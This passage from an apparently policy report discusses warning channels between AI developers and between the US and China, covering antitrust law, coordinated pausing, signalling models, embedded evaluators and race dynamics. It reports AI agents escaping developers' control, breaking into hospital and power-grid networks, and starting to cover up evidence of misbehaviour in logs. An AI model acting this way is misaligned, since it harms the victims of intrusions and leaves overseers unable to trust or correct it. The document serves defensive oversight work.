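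The uncertainty has limited cooperation between developers. Some Chinese companies have trained their own models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that because of antitrust concerns its members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

Cybersecurity once had the same problem. In April 2014 the US competition authorities stated that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Companies still feared private lawsuits and state law, and in December 2015 Congress passed an explicit exemption. The exemption does not cover the newer risks from AI models.

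The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in the U.S. Senate in July, would do something similar for AI. Companies could exchange information in good faith about listed risks, including AI that escapes its developer's control or helps build cyberweapons. They would have to prove that they acted only for security, and could not use the exemption to share prices or costs. The bill would probably cover Alder's warning, though minor misconduct might fall outside the list.

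Supporters say that with legal cover, companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent", as an advocate quoted by Senator Schiff's office (2026) put it. The contributors to Just Security also support the bill, and their organisation advised its sponsors. But Newsbeast reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, warned that large companies could use an exemption to put up barriers against smaller rivals. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported similar doubts among lawmakers and smaller technology companies.

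*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Members of Congress were still trying to add other provisions to the bill at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A line for factual warnings need not wait for the bill to pass. Lehane thinks OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind need no waiver to coordinate on safety, and a message about a corrupted library contains nothing about prices, customers or release dates. Lawyers can approve the message form in advance and read the completed messages afterwards.

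An antitrust exemption would not protect Alder if a victim sued over the stolen passwords and used the warning as evidence. As with a first notice to a victim, Alder should include only what it has confirmed in the warning and leave out who was at fault. The company that receives a warning also takes on some risk, because ignoring it will look worse than never having received it. Duty officers should therefore record what they checked, even when they find nothing.

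Warnings about training are harder to give without revealing trade secrets. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of leaking details of its model designs. It said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but they dispute this. One of them told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, that he was accused of using "unsanctioned channels". Whoever is right, an engineer who has heard about this case will hesitate to call a competitor with a warning. An approved line and written authority to use it would make the call much safer for the engineer.

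The message can also omit the model's design. OpenAI could have warned others to look for agents that received rewards after attacking broken tools, without explaining how it built the model. Anthropic has set a similar limit with METR, whose staff get access much like an employee's. Anthropic told its own employees to share information with them, except on certain subjects, including model architectures.

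Some warnings would spread a dangerous method. If a developer discovers that a certain kind of training makes agents very good at escaping, a full description would help a careless rival repeat it. The first message should therefore contain only the signs to look for. If a receiver recognises them in one of its own runs, a named specialist can get more details by phone. This delays the companies that need the details, but probably by less than an hour.

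More members would make the line more useful but less private. Suppose, for illustration, that each company has a 1% chance of leaking any one warning, independently of the others. With six receivers, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 6%. With 40 it is about 33%:

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

This is the main reason for having associates, who receive only the warnings that concern them.

A crisis line with only a few members would leave other developers exposed. Just Security reports that neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any startup belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, has argued that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could let them set the rules for everyone else. A line that warned its members early but left their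 competitors to be hacked would support his complaint.

Membership should therefore depend on published conditions, such as keeping a duty officer and taking part in tests. Members should also warn any outsider they know to be in danger. The Forum already plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers. American companies are unlikely to let Chinese ones join, given the dispute over distillation, so warnings to China will probably have to go through governments.

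### Asking others to stop

Alder asked the other companies only to check their machines. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a much more demanding arrangement, which they called coordinated pausing. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails the tests, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers are told, and they pause related work too.
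4. The developers analyse the capability and put safety measures in place.
5. They resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four ways developers could pause together: voluntarily under public pressure, under a contract with one another, by hiring the same auditor and agreeing to pause if any of their models failed, or because the law required it. The appeal is that a careful company can stop without falling behind, because its competitors stop too. A single company that refuses can spoil this, because the others lose ground to it while they wait.

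The receiver also needs much better evidence before it stops work than before it checks a list. In an example with invented numbers, ignoring a true warning would cost the receiver $100 million, and either checking its machines or pausing a training run would prevent the loss. The check takes $1,000 of engineers' time, so it is worth doing if there is even a 0.001% chance that the warning is true. A week's pause costs $14 million, so it is worth doing only if the chance is above 14%. The receiver will demand still stronger evidence if most of the harm would fall on other people.

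That evidence is also harder to get. Birch could check its own machines for Gridleaf within an hour, but if Alder reported that its newest model could evade all monitoring, Birch might need weeks of tests to find out whether its own model could too. In the meantime, Alder would benefit commercially from Birch's pause, whatever Alder's reasons for requesting it.

Competition law is a bigger problem here too, because an agreement between rivals to delay their products can look like an illegal limit on output. Alaga and Schuett call it an obstacle. The Schiff–Banks bill would allow such agreements if their only purpose was to reduce the listed risks. Companies would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. They would not have to wait for approval, so they could prepare a form in advance and send it at night if needed. The attorney general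 could ask a court to stop a pause that was likely to make the risks worse.

The government may have little sympathy for such agreements. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Koenig, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, October 2026).

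A line between developers should therefore begin with warnings that only inform. A sender can also say what it has stopped on its own side, and each receiver can decide independently whether to do the same. If members later want to promise to pause together, they should do so in a separate agreement with its own evidence standards, so that a dispute over pausing does not delay an urgent warning, such as one about a stolen password.

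## A line between governments

An urgent warning from a laboratory in San Francisco to one in Hangzhou would probably have to go through both governments. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel that could carry such a warning. By late November neither government had said publicly who would answer messages on the channel or what would count as an incident.

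### From the first proposal to the September agreement

Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, published his proposal for an AI hotline in June 2024 on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. He modelled it on two Cold War agreements. The first set up the Washington–Moscow line in 1963, and the second, from 1971, dealt with accidents involving nuclear weapons and warnings of planned missile launches. In an AI version, each country could also tell the other about major training runs and new military AI systems.

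Ruhl imagined two calls. In one, an American autonomous craft loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military tells China's that the craft's actions are unintended. In the other, China learns that an AI system built in a third country is amassing resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, so it calls Washington.

The two governments were already talking when he wrote. They had held their first high-level discussion of AI's dangers near San Francisco in 2023, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. The Geneva meeting went badly, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Four people who attended said the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's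 national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Even so, in November 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing talks until spring 2026, when both governments became alarmed by Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented hacking abilities. South China Morning Post (2026) reported that after Trump visited Beijing in May, China confirmed the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent did not think such discussions would happen if China were leading the race, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

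Bessent made the American offer on 20 September, at trade talks in Manhattan. Each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The American side kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks. Those controls had taken over the Geneva meeting, but they were also the subject China most wanted to reopen, so excluding them left China with less to gain. Chinese officials confirmed that the talks had covered AI without saying whether they accepted the offer, but by 25 September they had agreed to a channel.

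### Two accounts of one agreement

The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late that evening, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. The American wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

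| Point | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | The two countries agreed to establish one for SI incidents | The two countries agree to establish one for AI incidents |

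The main difference is the name. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and he wants all US documents to use the new term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Beijing said it "respects the US side's wording" but kept its own. The two terms presumably mean the same thing. Still, a fairly ordinary agent can break into a hospital's computer systems, and an official looking for a reason not to send a warning could argue that the agent was not superintelligent. The written trigger for a warning should therefore describe what the system did rather than how intelligent it is.

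Both texts also describe the channel as something the governments will set up, so it probably did not exist yet in September.

### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations, an American non-profit, that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and repeated that the countries had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents.

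Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state-run newspaper, reported that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but its report does not mention the channel. The next day Trump said they had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement Bessent described also concerns how armies use AI, not how one country warns another about an accident.

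It is unclear whether officials held the separate round of AI talks due that month. Neither government seems to have announced one by late November, and no published result is apparent. China usually announces such meetings. Its commerce ministry reported a first AI dialogue within days of the September trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). It announced the new trade council's 13 November meeting the next day (Global Times, *China, US hold first meeting of trade council*, 2026), and the farm-trade talks of 23–24 November the day after they ended (News, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026).

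The silence therefore suggests that officials had not met, but they may have met privately, since AI incidents are a more sensitive subject than soybean trade. The leaders' conversation may also have been the promised exchange, which is how the Korea Times had interpreted the White House text in September. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but that meeting had not yet happened when NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026), an interview with two China specialists, was recorded on 23 November.

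### What the two sides still have to settle

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had published the basic operating rules.

| Question | What officials have said | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a warning? | The American offer covered incidents that amount to national security events. Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving the sender's own models | A threshold that both sides accept, or any examples |
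| Who staffs the channel? | – | The agency at each end, its hours and its authority |
| What does a message look like? | Notification should be direct and swift | Voice or text, the language and the required facts |
| What follows an alert? | – | Any duty to reply, investigate, stop a system or warn companies |

A channel that covers only a country's own models would leave out Ruhl's case of a dangerous system in a third country. The governments could fix this by also allowing questions and warnings about other people's systems.

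Analysts disagree about the trigger. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

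An AI agent that reads a hospital's maintenance records and changes nothing would meet Triolo's condition but not Chan's. American companies have tens of thousands of suspicious events under review, so Triolo's condition could produce more warnings than the channel can handle. Chan's would produce few, but a warning might come only after the hospital had shut down. A middle option would be to trigger a warning on unauthorised access to any system whose failure could cause serious harm, whether or not it has failed. Technical staff could cover lesser break-ins in a monthly exchange.

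Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. This distinction is useful to the sender, who may know which of the two has happened, but the receiver usually won't know, at least in the first hour. A government is unlikely to announce its own attack, so the channel would mostly carry news of accidents, along with questions and denials about suspected attacks. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders.

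Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two governments can agree on. The United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each will be wary of revealing much. He still thinks talking could help both governments understand the risks. In *Before the first AI crisis*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for a "habit of talking" before the first crisis. The two views are largely compatible, because even without a detailed agreement, officials can send a daily test message and discuss an old, public incident once a month, which takes little effort and reveals almost nothing.

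### One alert from start to finish

Suppose Alder, the invented developer from the earlier example, is testing an agent, and the agent gets into the control network of a power company in Guangdong. The times below are also invented and assume that everyone has prepared.

| Step | Time needed | Where time is lost | Why someone might hold the message back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder notices and confirms where the agent went | 60 minutes | Nobody is watching that test | Staff see it as one more strange test result |
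| Alder tells the US government | 15 minutes | The duty officer has no number to call | Lawyers fear a lawsuit, or managers want to protect an unreleased model |
| American officials judge the report | 45 minutes | Several agencies think they are in charge | The warning could reveal a model's abilities, or a weakness that American spies would like to use |
| Washington warns Beijing | 15 minutes | The person who answers needs permission to accept the message | Officials want to avoid embarrassment before a summit |
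| Chinese officials tell the power company, which shuts the agent out | 60 minutes | They have to translate technical details and find the right engineer | Security officers want to watch the intruder first |

The whole chain takes three and a quarter hours. Alder can probably stop its own agent long before that, so the warning is mainly about what the agent leaves behind, such as stolen passwords, a planted program or a copy on another server. The warning also reaches the Chinese investigators who are examining an intrusion from an American address and deciding how to classify it. If the agent got in through software that Chinese AI developers also use, the Chinese government can tell them to check their machines.

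Alder should also try to ring the power company. But the company might suspect that a stranger calling from America about an intruder in the grid is the intruder, so it would still need the official warning to confirm the call.

In the real cases of 2026, most of the delay came at the beginning. Even a perfectly staffed channel would not have shortened the 84 days before OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach. This is why Triolo thinks both governments first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and only then a threshold for telling each other. As the earlier hospital example showed, existing laws can leave a foreign break-in unreported. But the governments can open the channel before passing new laws, because a company can report voluntarily and a victim's government can use the line to ask a question.

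Officials have the most reasons to stay silent at the third step. Suppose the agent found an unknown flaw in the power company's equipment. Warning Beijing would let China repair the flaw, and an intelligence agency might prefer to leave it unrepaired. A time limit could help. The duty officer would send the warning after 45 minutes unless a named senior official ordered a delay in writing. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious runs works much the same way.

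### When an accident looks like an attack

The greatest danger for governments is that a victim mistakes an AI agent's intrusion for a deliberate attack. The power company's investigators would see an intruder working from rented American computers, using stolen passwords and perhaps deleting logs. If hundreds of agents worked together, as in the Hugging Face attack, the intrusion would look even more like an organised campaign. Hugging Face's investigators did not guess that a developer's test was responsible, even though they had no military rivalry to bias their judgement.

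If this happened during a naval exercise near Taiwan, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect that the United States was preparing to cut off the power. They could respond with a cyberattack or put forces on alert, and either would seem unprovoked to American officials who knew nothing about Alder's test. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that the countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. They could therefore misread a technical event as an attack.

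Nobody knows how likely this is. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or escalate a war. None of the known incidents of 2026 led to a military response. Still, the first message costs so little to prepare that officials should do it before they have a good estimate of the risk. For the Guangdong case, it could read:

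> An AI agent that an American company was testing entered the Guangdong power company's control network at 20:10 Beijing time. The company did not intend this, and no US government agency ordered it. The company stopped the agent at 20:50 and is looking for copies. We do not yet know whether the agent changed any settings. Please block the attached addresses and change the listed passwords. We will write again by 00:30.

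The third sentence matters most and will be the hardest to write. Before sending it, the duty officer has to ask the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which are reluctant to discuss their operations even with other officials. The US government should therefore choose one person in each agency beforehand who can answer that question within minutes. Otherwise the message may arrive without the sentence, and Chinese officials may draw conclusions from its absence.

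Johnson's message about the USS Liberty in 1967 is a good model, apart from its incomplete assurance that the aircraft were only going to investigate. If American officials gave a similar assurance about Alder's agent and Chinese engineers then found altered settings, they would have reason to doubt the rest of the message. It is safer for officials to say "we do not yet know" than to give an assurance that nobody has checked.

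### How the channel compares with the Cold War line

The incident channel is most like the Washington–Moscow line in having few parties, but each government must also reach companies it does not run.

It is less clear that both sides fear the same disaster. Both leaders talk about keeping AI under human control, and in September Xi said the countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. But three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States issued new restrictions on remote access to advanced chips. Frudd also quotes Bessent, the official most closely associated with the channel, as saying that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. This is wrong, since American models caused the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins. If Bessent believes this, he may be slow to send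 a warning about an American system, and Chinese officials who hear the claim may expect the United States to use the channel for accusations.

The Washington–Moscow line had one decision-maker at each end, but nobody has said who will receive an AI warning. The US treasury secretary negotiated the channel, the director of national intelligence heads the new Super Intelligence Force, and the Department of Commerce has the AI safety researchers. In China, the foreign ministry announced the channel, while the commerce ministry placed the first AI dialogue under its trade talks. Trade officials meet often, but they are probably the wrong people to call at night about a power station, and a quarrel over tariffs could freeze the safety talks too. According to Mint, the governments had extended their trade truce by only two months beyond 10 November.

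There is also no public sign of routine use, such as test messages, although this is probably the easiest feature to copy. Routine use would give some early evidence on whether China will answer, which American officials have reason to doubt after the calls of 2001 and 2023.

### Other ways to carry the warning

The two governments could use lines they already have. Ruhl noted that Beijing and Washington have had a hotline since 1998 and a telephone link between their armed forces since 2008. The military link reportedly proved useful in 2020, when General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, reassured a Chinese counterpart who feared a surprise attack. The governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communication, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

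Existing lines need no new equipment and can reach people with authority. But China may not answer, and the officers on duty may not understand a technical warning. A general who calls about a company's runaway agent may also make an accident look like a military act. The military link is still a sensible backup for a suspected attack on a power grid or nuclear system, because the receiver will want to hear from the people who control the weapons.

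AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would be better at explaining which files to check. Triolo suggests that these institutes or new regulators could house the channel's technical staff. Their experts could get to know each other through routine exchanges about testing. A conversation between two engineers is also less likely to attract press attention. But an institute can't give assurances about what its country's armed forces are doing, and it may have nobody on duty at night. It would work best as a second contact, for questions that follow the first warning.

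A multilateral body could reach more of the countries at risk than a channel between Washington and Beijing, which would not have helped the Australian government portal that was among the victims of 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's CATALINK project aims to build a resilient global communications system to prevent conflicts from starting or escalating. In a system with many members, another government could pass on a warning if relations between the two largest powers had broken down.

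A larger group would take longer to agree on rules and would be more likely to leak a message. The Trump administration is also hostile to anything that resembles global regulation, although a shared telephone list would not regulate anyone. A modest version could start with one duty contact in each participating country and a common message form, and would have no power to investigate or give orders. The United States and China could test the form between themselves first, and use the 1998 hotline for anything urgent until the new channel is staffed.

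## What makes a warning believed and answered

Even when a crisis line works, whoever receives a warning still has to decide whether it is true. Suppose Alder, the invented developer from the earlier examples, calls its competitor Birch and says that a popular training method makes agents attack the systems around them. The warning may be true, or Alder may want Birch to lose a week of training.

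A developer with a real emergency may also say nothing. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, he said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Another developer may worry that any warning it sends will appear on a similar list.

The receiver has motives too. Birch may ignore a true warning because stopping is expensive, or exploit it by rushing out a product while Alder's model is switched off. If Alder expects that, it has another reason to stay silent.

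### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it, isn't committed to anything by it, and gives the receiver no way to check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard analysis in 1982. In their model, the sender knows something the receiver doesn't, and wants a somewhat different reaction from the one the receiver would choose if it knew the truth. They found that the sender can still convey some information, but only imprecisely, and less precisely the further apart the two sides' interests are.

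Suppose danger is measured from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Birch wants its reaction to match the danger, but Alder always wants a reaction 10 points stronger. If Birch believed the exact numbers Alder reported, Alder would add 10 to the true figure. Birch would learn to subtract 10, Alder would add more, and soon Birch could learn nothing from the numbers.

In the standard version of the model, Alder can convey at most whether the danger is "minor", below 30, or "serious", above 30. Birch reacts to each word with the middle of its range, 15 or 65. When the danger is exactly 30, Alder wants a reaction of 40, which is 25 points from both, so Alder gains nothing by choosing the wrong word. If Alder wanted Birch to overreact by 25 points or more, Birch could learn nothing from any message.

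This is a reason to use a few fixed grades on a crisis line instead of a fine scale. It also shows when a warning can be believed without further evidence. If Alder warns Birch about a corrupted file, Alder gains nothing from Birch searching its own servers, so Alder has little reason to lie about the file.

A costly signal is an action that is worth taking for an honest sender but not for a dishonest one. Michael Spence introduced the idea in 1973 to explain how employers can learn something about an applicant from a degree. Suppose one developer, Alder, would gain $10 million in sales if its rival, Birch, paused for a week, but would lose $14 million by pausing for a week itself. If Alder paused first and its warning was a bluff, it would lose $4 million even if Birch believed the warning and paused too. An honest Alder that expected to avoid a $100 million loss would still pause.

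### How far a warning should change the receiver's mind

Let p be the chance of an emergency before anyone sends a warning. Let h be the chance that the sender warns when the emergency is real, and f the chance that it warns when there is none. After a warning, the chance that the emergency is real is:

hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

The table applies this to 1,000 occasions with p = 0.05, so 50 of them are real emergencies. All the numbers are invented.

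| | Often exaggerates (h = 0.9, f = 0.3) | Rarely exaggerates (h = 0.9, f = 0.02) | Rarely exaggerates, often stays silent (h = 0.3, f = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True warnings | 45 | 45 | 15 |
| False warnings | 285 | 19 | 19 |
| Chance that a warning is true | 14% | 70% | 44% |
| Emergencies with no warning | 5 | 5 | 35 |

A receiver who acts when the chance that a warning is true is above 25% would ignore the first sender and act on warnings from the other two. The first sender could reach that threshold by cutting its false-warning rate from 30% to about 14%. Warning of every real emergency would barely help, raising the chance that a warning is true only from 14% to 15%. The third sender's warnings are believable, but it gives no warning of 35 of the 50 emergencies. A crisis line therefore needs a low f so that people act on warnings and a high h so that they hear about emergencies.

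The receiver's threshold for acting depends on the cost of the precaution and the size of the loss it would prevent. A $5 million precaution that would prevent a $20 million loss is worth taking when the chance of that loss is above 5/20, or 25%. If three-quarters of the loss would fall on other people, a selfish receiver would count only its own $5 million share and wait until the loss was certain. A law that made the receiver pay for the whole loss would bring the threshold back to 25%.

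Cheap precautions have much lower thresholds, so Birch should make a $1,000 check like the one in the earlier example even for the sender who often exaggerates. A sender that expects to be doubted should therefore ask for the cheapest useful step first.

The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. Birch does not know h or f and can only estimate them from a few past warnings. If Alder learns that Birch acts above 25%, it can build trust with true warnings and then send a false one. A second warning adds little if its sender has merely read the first. Birch also decides only once in the model, but in reality it can take a minor precaution now and look again in an hour.

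### Records that outsiders can check

Alder can lower f by attaching evidence that would be hard for it to fake, such as server logs whose digital fingerprints it has already given to an outside party.

Web security offers a good precedent. Browsers rely on digital certificates to confirm that websites are genuine. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued them, and made a false certificate for Google. Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, a system in which issuers record their certificates in public logs that nobody can secretly alter.

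In 2015 Google noticed from these logs that Symantec, a large issuer, had created certificates for Google's own address without permission. Symantec said they came from internal testing and that it had wrongly issued 23 test certificates in all. Google found more within minutes, and Symantec then found over 2,000 others. The company may have been careless rather than dishonest, but without the logs outsiders would have had little reason to doubt its first count.

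AI developers cannot publish their logs in the same way, because the logs contain customers' data and details of training. They can publish the fingerprints and let a trusted outsider read the records. However, a fingerprint cannot show whether an agent altered a record before the developer saved it. In October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It argued that developers should protect their logging tools as security-critical infrastructure. This means paying for separate storage and for a team that the people running the experiments cannot overrule.

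### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone still has to read the private records. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators' tasks would include reporting incidents, according to the pledge quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Anthropic committed immediately, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

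Giving outside testers access during development matters because the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders who tested only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier.

The terms of three later arrangements are partly public. The table combines Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research and Transluce, like METR, study how AI models misbehave.

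| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and some staff | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests and transcripts |
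| Limits on publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| What evaluators can say about the limits | They can publicly dispute a redaction | They can explain how redactions affect their conclusions | They can list the access they asked for and what OpenAI refused |

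The Anthropic arrangement has already produced a public disagreement, which is good evidence that embedded evaluators can contradict their host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

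Outsiders still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report that Anthropic made no redactions in their earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although it then had the right to veto publication. They had relied solely on the company's internal risk report, so they probably had fewer secrets to reveal.

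OpenAI's programme, which also includes METR and the research company Goodfire, falls further short of the pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone not on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carried the NPR report. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but agrees that it does not meet Altman's promise.

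The independence of evaluators is also disputed. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close socially to Anthropic's staff to be a real check, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine. Yet Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports on an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties. METR and Transluce have a stronger claim to independence, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months and Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace.

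These agreements were designed for studies that last weeks or months, while a crisis line needs someone who can vouch for a warning within an hour. Developers could add a clause that lets an embedded evaluator read the relevant logs at any time and send one of three approved sentences: the evidence supports the warning, the evidence contradicts it, or the evaluator could not see enough to judge. The company could not edit the answer, which would reveal no trade secrets. The clause would lower f because Alder would also have to deceive the evaluator.

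Evaluators could also raise h, because a company has less to gain from hiding an incident if it knows an outsider has seen it. But this would add another group of people who hold secrets and whom attackers may target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its computers, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Pausing one's own work first

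A developer that wants others to stop can stop first, but this is less persuasive if it gives up little by stopping. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a large series of tests and lost little by stopping then, so American officials had good reason to be suspicious. The United States and Britain joined a moratorium that autumn, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

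In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests less than two months later. Kennedy's promise may have helped, but negotiations were already under way, and the American and Soviet governments both wanted to reduce tension after the Cuban missile crisis.

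An AI developer that pauses the day after completing its largest training run resembles the Soviet Union in 1958, which suspended nuclear testing just after finishing a series of tests. A pause is more convincing if it interrupts valuable work and an evaluator can confirm that the computers have stopped. But interrupting valuable work is expensive. If every sender had to pause before anyone took its warning seriously, an honest sender who was only half sure might say nothing, and h would fall. It makes sense to expect a pause from a company that asks rivals to pause, but not from one that reports a stolen password.

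### What models of an AI race add

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when rival companies would stop developing a dangerous technology without a government forcing them to. In their model, two companies develop the technology until each decides to stop for good. The more advanced a company's technology is, the more it earns and the less its rival earns, but further development also risks a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits.

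If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the gain from a little more development no longer exceeds the danger, for example where another month would raise all future profits by 2% but carry a 2% risk of disaster. If news of a stop travels slowly, the companies may race until disaster strikes. With faster news they do stop, though each would prefer to stop second. The most they can overshoot that point shrinks in proportion to the average delay.

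Fudenberg and Koh then let each company suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. They assume that each company would stop immediately if it knew the other would too. With low trust, the race always ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the companies may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race for ever.

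Greater transparency can at first make it harder for companies to pause. At intermediate levels of trust, when news travels somewhat faster, each company loses little by waiting to see whether the other has really stopped, so neither wants to go first. Stopping becomes stable again only when news travels faster still. Two companies that want to pause might therefore do better to agree on a common start time, with evaluators at both who confirm the stop within minutes, than to promise each other weekly reports.

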